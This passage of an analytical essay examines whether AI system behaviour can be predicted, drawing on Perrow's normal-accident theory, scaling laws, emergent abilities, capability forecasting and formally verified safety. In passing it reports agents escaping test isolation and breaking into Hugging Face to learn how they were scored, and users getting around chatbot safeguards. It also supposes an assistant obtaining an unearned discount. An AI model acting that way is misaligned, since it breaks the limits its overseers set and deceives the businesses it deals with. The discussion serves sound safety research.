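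His evidence from AI mostly shows agents pursuing goals in unforeseen ways, and shows much less clearly that they develop unforeseen goals. In one experiment, agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them across the arena, exploiting a quirk in the simulated physics that the researchers had not anticipated. But they were still trying to find the hiders, which is what their training rewarded. In another experiment, researchers gave one agent in a simulated village the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the villagers ended up organising and attending it. Nobody had arranged how that goal would spread, but the researchers had supplied it.

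### Perrow and Three Mile Island

The idea that some accidents arise from a system as a whole is older than modern AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, first in the article *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) and then in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inescapable in certain systems, even if they are rare.

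Two features make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which Ohio University's *Book Review* defines as the possibility that two or more separate failures will interact in unexpected ways. The second is tight coupling, where parts affect one another quickly and strongly, leaving people little time to think. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* shows that a system can have either feature without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is clear even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

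Three Mile Island had both. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier blocked the flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, and stuck. Its indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators believed it was shut. All this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the core's cooling water. During that time the operators followed their training and reduced the emergency water supply, and more than half the core melted.

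According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any of them alone, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Such combinations are hard to foresee because there are so many. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 41 billion groups of four. Adding one part adds 1,000 pairs and about 166 million groups of four. Most of these groups never interact, but no one can test them all to find out which do.

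Nobody foresees the combination because the system is complex, and tight coupling leaves little time to interrupt it. The combination can occur without any broken part, as it did with the Mars lander. An AI assistant that drafts emails for someone to read the next morning is loosely coupled. If it passes its drafts to other agents that act on them within seconds, a mistake can set off many further actions before anyone sees it.

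Several writers applied Perrow's theory to AI before chatbots became popular. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, treated the AI and the people running it as one system that has to be reliable as a whole. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises Maas's 2018 argument that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is opaque and acts fast, and because its designers have competing objectives and are racing one another.

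Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than is often assumed. He did not class Bhopal, Chernobyl or Challenger as system accidents, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. He also thought ordinary component failures were far more common than system accidents. If AI is similar, careful engineering can prevent most of its failures.

### A forecaster less capable than the system

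An AI system might also be hard to predict because it is more capable than the person predicting it, even if its design is simple. Yampolskiy (2019) argues this in *Unpredictability of AI* with a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

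The proof shows less than it seems to, because a person with a copy of the program could run it first on the same inputs and read off its decisions without needing any intelligence of their own. Some decisions are also easy to predict. For example, a chess player with only one legal move will make it, however brilliant the player. It is still plausible that nobody can predict every decision of a much more capable system by thought alone, though Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

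He also accepts that we may be able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. As a player gets better, we can be more confident about the result even though its next move becomes harder to predict.

This is less reassuring outside chess, because the rules of chess limit what a player can do to win. Yampolskiy points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. If someone tells a very capable assistant to find the cheapest possible flight, we can predict that the flight will be cheap, but not whether the assistant will get the price by claiming a discount the customer isn't entitled to.

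Yampolskiy's argument leaves only the outcome open to prediction, and predicting it requires knowing the system's goal. If Hendrycks is right that a system may acquire goals nobody specified, forecasters cannot rely on predicting the outcome either.

### Is "complex" another word for unpredictable?

Critics of the complex-systems view object that it is partly circular. If "complex" means hard to understand, then calling a system complex already implies that it is hard to predict and control. Hendrycks is open to this charge because his working definition of a complex system requires that one cannot, in practice, derive its features from its isolated parts. He also says that complexity can lie in our understanding rather than in the system itself. Superconductivity, which Anderson used to show how hard such derivations are, seemed complex until physicists realised that the electrons form pairs.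 It became fairly simple once they treated pairs as the basic unit. Neural networks might also prove fairly simple if someone finds the right unit.

Perrow acknowledged a similar problem. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which he concedes that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry is partly from how often it has accidents, which he calls a "possible circularity". They also find that his chart of industries predicts accidents poorly. It puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most at risk, but when they wrote, no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners had a remarkably low accident rate. Mining, which is fairly low on the chart, has always been dangerous.

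Leveson and colleagues would fix the theory by judging each system from its design. For an AI agent, this could mean counting the loops that feed its output back as input and measuring how long people have to step in before an action takes effect. Researchers could then check whether agents with more loops and less time for people to step in surprise their developers more often. Because this prediction could turn out to be false, the thesis would no longer be circular.

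### Learning from repeated attempts

Many of the cautionary tales in this literature describe a single attempt to change a system. In 1989, for example, Mexico City allowed people to drive only on certain days, depending on their number plates. Pollution fell at first, then rose above its old level as people bought extra cars, many of them old and dirty. Critics reply that a government can learn from the feedback that defeated its first attempt and try something better.

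There is evidence for this in high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which have operated dangerous technology for long periods with few accidents. Among other habits, they report and study near misses. Hendrycks notes, however, that these organisations' processes had stayed largely unchanged for decades, so lessons from one year still applied in the next. A company that adds a new kind of component to its AI assistant every few months has no comparable record to learn from.

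Three Mile Island shows how much a risk estimate depends on which systems are counted as the same. By the time of the accident, the world had 500 reactor-years of experience with nuclear power, according to Ohio University, but fewer than 35 came from reactors as large as the one that failed. If there had been no serious accidents in those 500 reactor-years, one could have said with 95% confidence that the risk was below about 0.6% a year. If only the large reactors counted as relevant, a record without accidents would still have been consistent with a risk of more than 8% a year.

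### Partial modularity

Modules can be useful even when they don't fully isolate the parts of a system from each other. The complaint about the US government doesn't account for how much worse things might have gone without separate branches. Leveson and colleagues give a better documented example in air traffic control, which they say is safe because engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Engineers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

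Developers could do something similar with agents. They may not be able to divide the network into modules, but they choose how the model connects to its browser, its memory and other agents. For example, they can require a person's approval for purchases or keep text from web pages out of the memory. Such restrictions make agents slower and less convenient to use, and the competition that Maas describes pushes companies to avoid them.

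Leveson's approach to safety also requires less forecasting than Perrow's theory might suggest. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the approach to AI, describes how engineers first identify hazards, which are system states that precede a loss. They then redesign the system to eliminate the hazards or add controls that bring it back to normal. "The agent can spend money without approval" is a hazard whatever chain of events leads to it. That description stays useful after the agent gains a memory, although someone still has to check that the controls work and look for hazards the memory has added.

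### Neurons and firms

The usual examples of complex adaptive systems have parts that adapt for their own benefit, such as firms that move abroad to escape regulation or bacteria that evolve resistance to drugs. An artificial neuron does arithmetic and has no interests, so critics doubt that a neural network will resist control the way an economy does.

Defenders of the view have two replies. First, they suggest that groups of neurons inside a network might come to act like agents and preserve themselves. They compare this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which part of a person's mind seems to defend a compulsion against the person's own efforts to stop it. This is speculative, and the analogy is weak evidence about artificial networks. Second, they point out that the network operates among people, companies and other AI systems, which do adapt. For example, users who want a forbidden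 answer will keep rewording their request until they get it.

The second reply seems right, and it has become stronger as companies connect agents to one another. When an assistant hands work to other agents, some of the system's components pursue goals and change their behaviour in response to the others. The objection about neurons still applies to a model on its own, but it hardly applies to a system like this.

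### Which predictions can be checked

In 2023, defenders of the view wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks, but that they expected both to arise. The evidence from incidents since then is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but the evaluator METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how their test was scored. As in the hide-and-seek experiment, the agents used surprising means to pursue a goal fairly close to their task.

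Hendrycks also wrote that language models stayed fixed after training but that developers had strong incentives to make them adaptive. Developers have since partly done so, as assistants now keep memories that change their behaviour even where the model's weights stay the same. Larger models have also gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, such as three-digit addition.

Another testable prediction comes from *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which argues that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. To test this, researchers would need better data on the number of accidents per task in systems with few AI components and in systems with many. They would also have to separate accidents that began with a plain fault from those that came from an unexpected interaction. A rise in the total number of AI accidents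 would not confirm the prediction, because people use AI much more than they did in 2021.

The broadest claim, that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, is almost impossible to refute. A single unforeseen failure confirms it, and a year without one would not count against it, because Perrow expected system accidents to be rare.

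## The argument that behaviour is regular in the aggregate

Hendrycks said that averages work for a box of gas but not for an ant colony, and he classed neural networks with the ant colony. Researchers who take a third view think networks often behave more like the gas. They accept that single outputs may be unpredictable and that nobody can trace a decision through billions of parameters. But they expect a few measurable quantities to be enough to forecast what an AI system will be able to do and how often it will succeed.

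### A few variables instead of many

Krakauer and colleagues give this view a theoretical basis, although they doubt that anyone has shown it to hold for language models. Describing a liquid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one. With fluid dynamics, a physicist can instead predict the liquid's flow from a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure. They write that "emergence" in complexity science requires at least this much: a few large-scale variables can replace the many small-scale ones, a step they call coarse-graining, and still predict the system. The large-scale variables then "screen off" the small-scale ones, so a forecaster who knows the bulk quantities gains nothing by also learning where each molecule is. The large-scale theory need not be perfect. Economists forecast recessions from unemployment and interest rates without tracking every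 household, although their forecasts are rather poor.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways such large-scale order can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce a complicated result. For example, a quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of the way huge numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms bond. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so a skill the model turns out to have may simply come from that training. Similarly, a half-written computer program may do nothing useful until its programmer adds the last loop, but Krakauer and colleagues would not count the resulting jump in performance as emergence.

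For this reason they think most claims of emergence in language models misuse the word. The claims usually rest on test scores that either rise suddenly with size or show success at a task the developers never trained for. To show that a knowledge-in system has reorganised itself around a simpler description, researchers would have to examine the inside of the network, not just its scores. The most promising case they discuss is OthelloGPT, a network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

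The complaint about wording is fair, but a score measured from outside is useful to a forecaster if it predicts what a model will do, even if nobody has found anything inside the network that corresponds to it. Barometers were useful long before anyone knew what air consists of. However, a forecaster who doesn't know why a score works also doesn't know which changes to the system will stop it working.

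### Predicting success question by question

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a research programme that attempts to find such scores. Researchers measure what a task demands and what a system can do, then fit a statistical model to forecast the system's success from both. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried this on 15 language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their team included José Hernández-Orallo, an early proponent of the approach.

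Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or how unusual the question is. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit. A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They then ran the 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their simplified example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the system's ability on the second scale is below the demand. An average score can't support a forecast like this because it doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. For example, DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark would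 give the same chance of success on the easiest question as on the hardest.

To make the forecasts, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 when they withheld whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they withheld whole benchmarks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictor therefore lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. A language model trained to predict success directly from the question's wording did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks. This is decent evidence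 that a few well-chosen variables carry over to new cases better than a large amount of detail does.

*Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's *ADeLe* puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would be 71% accurate. The 2025 preprint also reports 0.88 as GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC measures how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, not the share of forecasts that are correct.

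Others have tried to extend such forecasts to agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that one can reliably rank agents' tasks by difficulty in advance on familiar benchmarks, but that doing so on unseen benchmarks remains an open problem. It also warns that if the data mix a strong agent with a weak one, a predictor can achieve a high AUROC by distinguishing the agents, without using any information about the tasks. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring each model separately.

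*Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits an agent's ability into a contribution from the model and one from the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to its tools. The sum of the two predicts success well, even for pairings of model and scaffold that the researchers had held back. In the simplest version of this kind of statistics, ability minus difficulty gives the logarithm of the odds of success. A scaffold that adds 1 to ability would then raise a 50% chance to 73% and a 90% chance to 96%. This regularity is useful to a company that swaps one familiar part for another, but less useful for predicting the effect of a kind of part that nobody has measured before.

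The 18 scales have a similar limit. They amount to a list of state variables, and a new kind of component may require a nineteenth. For example, an assistant with a browser has to ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, and a high score for reasoning or knowledge of chemistry does not guarantee that it will. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their questions include few tests of agent-like work. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) already uses the same set of questions in work on what systems tend to do (their propensities), not only what they can do. Researchers can also add scales, but only after they notice a new demand.

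### Smooth loss, surprising abilities

Sudden abilities are the hardest test of the aggregate view, and the dispute over them began with a success. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that average loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude as developers use bigger models, more data and more computing power. Researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

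*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. If *a* is 0.3, for example, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data.

Loss in this formula is an aggregate, much like pressure in a gas, but customers want a model that can add, translate or write programs. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws made general performance predictable, which they thought made it less risky to invest in large models, but that an ability at a specific task could appear abruptly. Both can happen because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can write. If arithmetic made up a millionth of the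 training text, a model could go from hopeless to perfect at it with hardly any effect on its average loss.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made such jumps famous. It catalogued 137 of them, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). The safety worry is that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill that its smaller predecessors showed no sign of.

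### How much of a jump is scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps resulted from researchers' choice of measure. All-or-nothing scoring has a stronger effect on longer answers than on three-digit sums. If errors are independent, the chance of getting a 20-token answer entirely right is *p*²⁰, where *p* is the chance of getting each token right.

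| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the arithmetic of GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI had built in several sizes. When they required whole answers to be correct, the scores jumped with size. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, the scores improved smoothly. They also made the test longer, because a short test can miss a low success rate. A model that gets 1% of answers right will score zero on a hundred questions more than a third of the time. With enough questions, every size of GPT-3 did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial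 credit. By choosing a harsh enough measure, they also produced new jumps in networks that process images.

Berti and colleagues are not fully convinced by this argument. If the right answer to a sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, a measure that gives partial credit for each correct token counts only one error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also think some of the smoothness comes from plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. In a few tasks, such as translating French into English, the jump remained even with partial credit.

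These are good reasons to care about whole answers, but they don't make whole answers unpredictable. A forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy per token and raise it to the 20th power to predict accuracy on 20-token answers. But this magnifies any error in the extrapolation. A forecaster who expects 0.97 per token when the truth is 0.99 will predict that 54% of answers are right, when 82% are. The calculation also assumes that errors within an answer are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not really true.

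Partial credit can also mislead in the other direction, by rewarding changes that have nothing to do with the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) gives an example using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each equally likely to be right, a model that always puts 100% on the first option scores 1.5 on average, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, then improved sharply. The sharp improvement remained when they used the Brier score or another continuous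 measure.

A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as evidence of a real reorganisation.

Researchers may also have had too few models to see the shape of the curve. Early studies often had about five, spread over many orders of magnitude, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump if no model falls on the steep part. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used many public models and found smooth S-shaped curves for tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. More surprisingly, models scoring only slightly above chance were often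 enough to forecast where the steep part would begin. Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025), which covered several thousand models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Some of the smooth curves went down as well as up, which makes it harder to extrapolate from a few points.

Some jumps seem both real and predictable. Gu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Berti and colleagues, trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. If biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it reduces the loss most. From this they derived that the lowest frequency at which a model of size *M* will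 learn a fact is proportional to *M*⁻⁽ᵅ⁺¹⁾, where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with size. If α is 0.3, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about twenty times rarer. The relationship also held for facts from Wikipedia in several families of models.

### Luck between training runs

Chance is another explanation for jumps. A random number called the seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Most plots of ability against size show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to find out what such plots leave out.

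Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on numbers of 40 digits. Scores rose steadily with network size for some random seeds and jumped for others. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The share in the successful group grew gradually with size. A plot with one run at each size will therefore show a jump wherever one run is in the failing group and the next is in the successful one. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, so scoring was not the whole explanation. No network with fewer than three layers succeeded, so there was also a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

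They found something similar in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset part of its final layers in 80 different random ways, then trained each version further on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all 80 versions failed to answer in the right format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as chance or better. A model three times the size did so consistently at 10%.

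If this holds more widely, a forecaster should predict both the probability that a training run will produce an ability and how strong the ability will be if it appears. Small experiments would need many repetitions. If 30% of runs succeed at some size, three runs will all fail about a third of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the size is too small. The finding is harder to use for the largest models, because developers can't afford to train them hundreds of times. Zhao and colleagues couldn't either, so their work doesn't show how much luck matters for those models.

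### Forecasting particular tasks from smaller models

Some forecasts of particular scores have succeeded. According to Berti and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it could predict GPT-4's performance using less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI didn't disclose the method, though, and said that some abilities remained unpredictable. Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted loss from computing power, then scores from loss, with relative errors of about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without such training, but this worked only for models up to about four times larger.

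Successes like these may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

They also found that trends could depend on seemingly harmless details. On one test of conversational question answering, the choice of text for measuring the loss determined which of two training collections appeared better. A test of common sense gave one research group an irregular curve and another a clean one, and the groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer options. Some of the irregularity came from flaws in the experiments, as when one test seemed to have no trend only because the models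 in one study were too similar. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might overcome such problems, so the 39% describes how well the usual methods did and is not a fixed limit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which replaces the usual formulas with a neural network, still calls reliable prediction of task scores a challenge.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) found scaling laws in models with only 4 million parameters when they tuned the training settings thoroughly, although many researchers had concluded that such laws were unreliable in small models. No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

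Their laws predicted the loss of models about ten times larger. At much larger scales, small errors in the fit had a large effect on the predictions. When *N* and *D* are very large, the predicted loss is almost equal to *E*, which is hard to estimate from small models. Their comparison of two network designs therefore depended on how they fitted *E*. When they fitted a separate *E* to each design, one eventually overtook the other, but when they assumed a common *E*, the other stayed ahead at every scale.

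The same paper states that loss works as a large-scale variable only when models are trained on the same data. Two such models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. In the terms of Krakauer and colleagues, loss screens off those differences. Berti and colleagues describe a clear case where the data differed, from Elhady and colleagues (2025), who trained one language model further on Basque. One version was trained only on Basque and the other on some English as well. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. The version without English had lost much of its ability to pick up a task from examples, and its loss on Basque text did not reflect this. A company that changes its training data, or adds a new training signal, can't assume that its old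 curve from loss to ability still applies.

### Trends across the whole field

Forecasters can also ignore how developers build models and extrapolate the best results over time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and found the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best models this was about 50 minutes in early 2025, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would reach nearly seven hours by the end of 2026. By then, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast seems to have been about right or somewhat too low.

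The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. This trend also predicted the direction of change correctly, but slightly underestimated the increase.

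The index is better for forecasting the field's progress than for forecasting how useful a particular model will be for a particular job. Later that month, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models roughly tied on the index. But when its staff graded the models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

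It is also unclear what keeps the trends going. In December 2026 Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven the recent growth in capabilities more than additional computing power had. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. An outsider who forecast those models' capabilities from computing power alone would typically have used too high a figure and would also have left out the effect of better algorithms. Forecasting from a trend over time avoids this problem because the trend includes the effect of new algorithms, even if the forecaster doesn't know what they are.

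The aggregate trends count against Landgrebe and Smith, because they continued even as developers kept changing how they trained models and what they connected to the models. But the trends continue only while useful inventions arrive at about the usual rate, which isn't guaranteed. They also average over hundreds of changes by many companies, so a company that is about to give its assistant a memory can't use them to predict the effect of that one change.

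### What would settle the question

Much of the evidence so far comes from researchers who fitted curves to results they already had. Forecasts that developers published before training a model or adding a component would be more convincing. Somebody else should choose the tasks, including some on which smaller models score close to zero, since that is where jumps happen. Each forecast should include a probability. If things that developers call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, the forecasts are trustworthy. With a hundred independent forecasts, luck alone would typically shift the result by about three percentage points, so a hit rate of 80% would be a clear sign of overconfidence. Forecasts about one model are not fully independent, because one unlucky training run can make many of them wrong, so the test would have to cover several models. It would also need separate forecasts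 for how often models misbehave and how well teams of agents perform, because accurate forecasts of task scores need not mean accurate forecasts of either.

A test that separates the aggregate view from its rivals would have to include forecasts about a new kind of component. Researchers could take two agents with the same measured abilities, give one a memory, and measure both again on the existing scales. They could then forecast how each agent will do on tasks new to both. If the scales predict success equally well for the two agents, they capture what matters about the memory. If the forecasts fail only for the agent with the memory, the list of variables is incomplete, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. Loss has already failed a comparable test with the two Basque models.

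Berti and colleagues, following Krakauer's group, also suggest looking inside the network for a simple mechanism that tracks an ability, and testing whether altering that mechanism changes the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been tested this way. Where researchers find a mechanism, they can check whether it is still there after the next round of training before they rely on a curve fitted to the old model.

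## The argument that predictability must come from restriction and proof

A company that wants to keep its assistant from overspending could measure how often the assistant overspends and extrapolate. The company could also have its payment service refuse any purchase that would take the month's total above $500. If the refusal works and the assistant has no other way to pay, nobody has to forecast what it will try to buy. Researchers who hold the fourth view want to treat advanced AI the same way. They accept that nobody can predict a capable system's behaviour in detail, so they want developers to set limits and prove mathematically that the system stays within them.

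### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest version of this programme. A guaranteed safe system, as the paper defines it, comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right. It produces a proof, or at least an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the spending limit, the world model would list the actions that cost money, and the specification would be that total spending never exceeds $500.

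Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the lowest grade is having none. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks higher, and causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher still, though not at the top. Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where developers can calculate how many possible cases their search has not yet covered.

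The verifier can check outputs before they take effect, so the network that produces them can remain a black box. Some guarantees therefore still hold when the model changes. If the company replaces its assistant's model with a newer one, a proof about the payment service remains valid because it never depended on the model's behaviour. Adding a new tool is different because it can change what the same output does in the world.

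Landgrebe and Smith would object that nobody can model the people around the system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier show that the system is safe in every case. This works well for the spending limit, which holds whatever the assistant reads on a web page, but badly for a rule such as "never give harmful advice", because almost any advice is harmful if the person receiving it might do anything.

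The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of this is at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe will stay safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

### Why passing tests is not enough

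Testing takes less work than proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it can support a claim about how often a system fails. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That estimate is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would get through a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. Testing provides even less assurance when people search for failures on purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

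Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use mathematical logic to explain what tests leave out. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, given input *x*, breaks a safety rule within *s* steps. Anyone can check a single case by running *P* for *s* steps. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the two claims that matter are:

*P* is unsafe: ∃*x* ∃*s* Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

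*P* is safe: ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

Logicians call a statement of the upper form Σ₁ and one of the lower form Π₁. One exploit, an input that makes the program do what it must never do, proves that *P* is unsafe. A passed test shows only that one input is harmless for the number of steps tested. A proof that *P* is safe has to cover every input and every number of steps.

A general method for determining which programs are safe would solve this problem, but Turing's theorem on the halting problem rules it out. Running a program that stops gives a finite proof that it stops, but no method can certify, for every program that never stops, that it runs forever.

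To apply the theorem to safety, Kang and Kim start with a program *Q* that is known to be unsafe. For any program *e*, they construct a new program that first simulates *e* and then, if *e* stops, behaves like *Q*. The simulation does no harm, so the new program is unsafe exactly when *e* stops. Anyone who could sort all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem.

Kang and Kim prove that even a very capable AI, trained on every exploit ever found, cannot get around this by proposing better tests. Suppose the AI proposes inputs, a checker runs them one by one, and the search stops after some budget. Any exploit the search reports is real. But if it declares a program safe whenever it finds nothing, it will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. If there were only finitely many mistakes, someone could list them in a table and have the checker consult the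 table first. The checker would then be right about every program, which contradicts the result about *Q*. A better AI finds more exploits sooner, but its failure to find one still does not prove that a program is safe.

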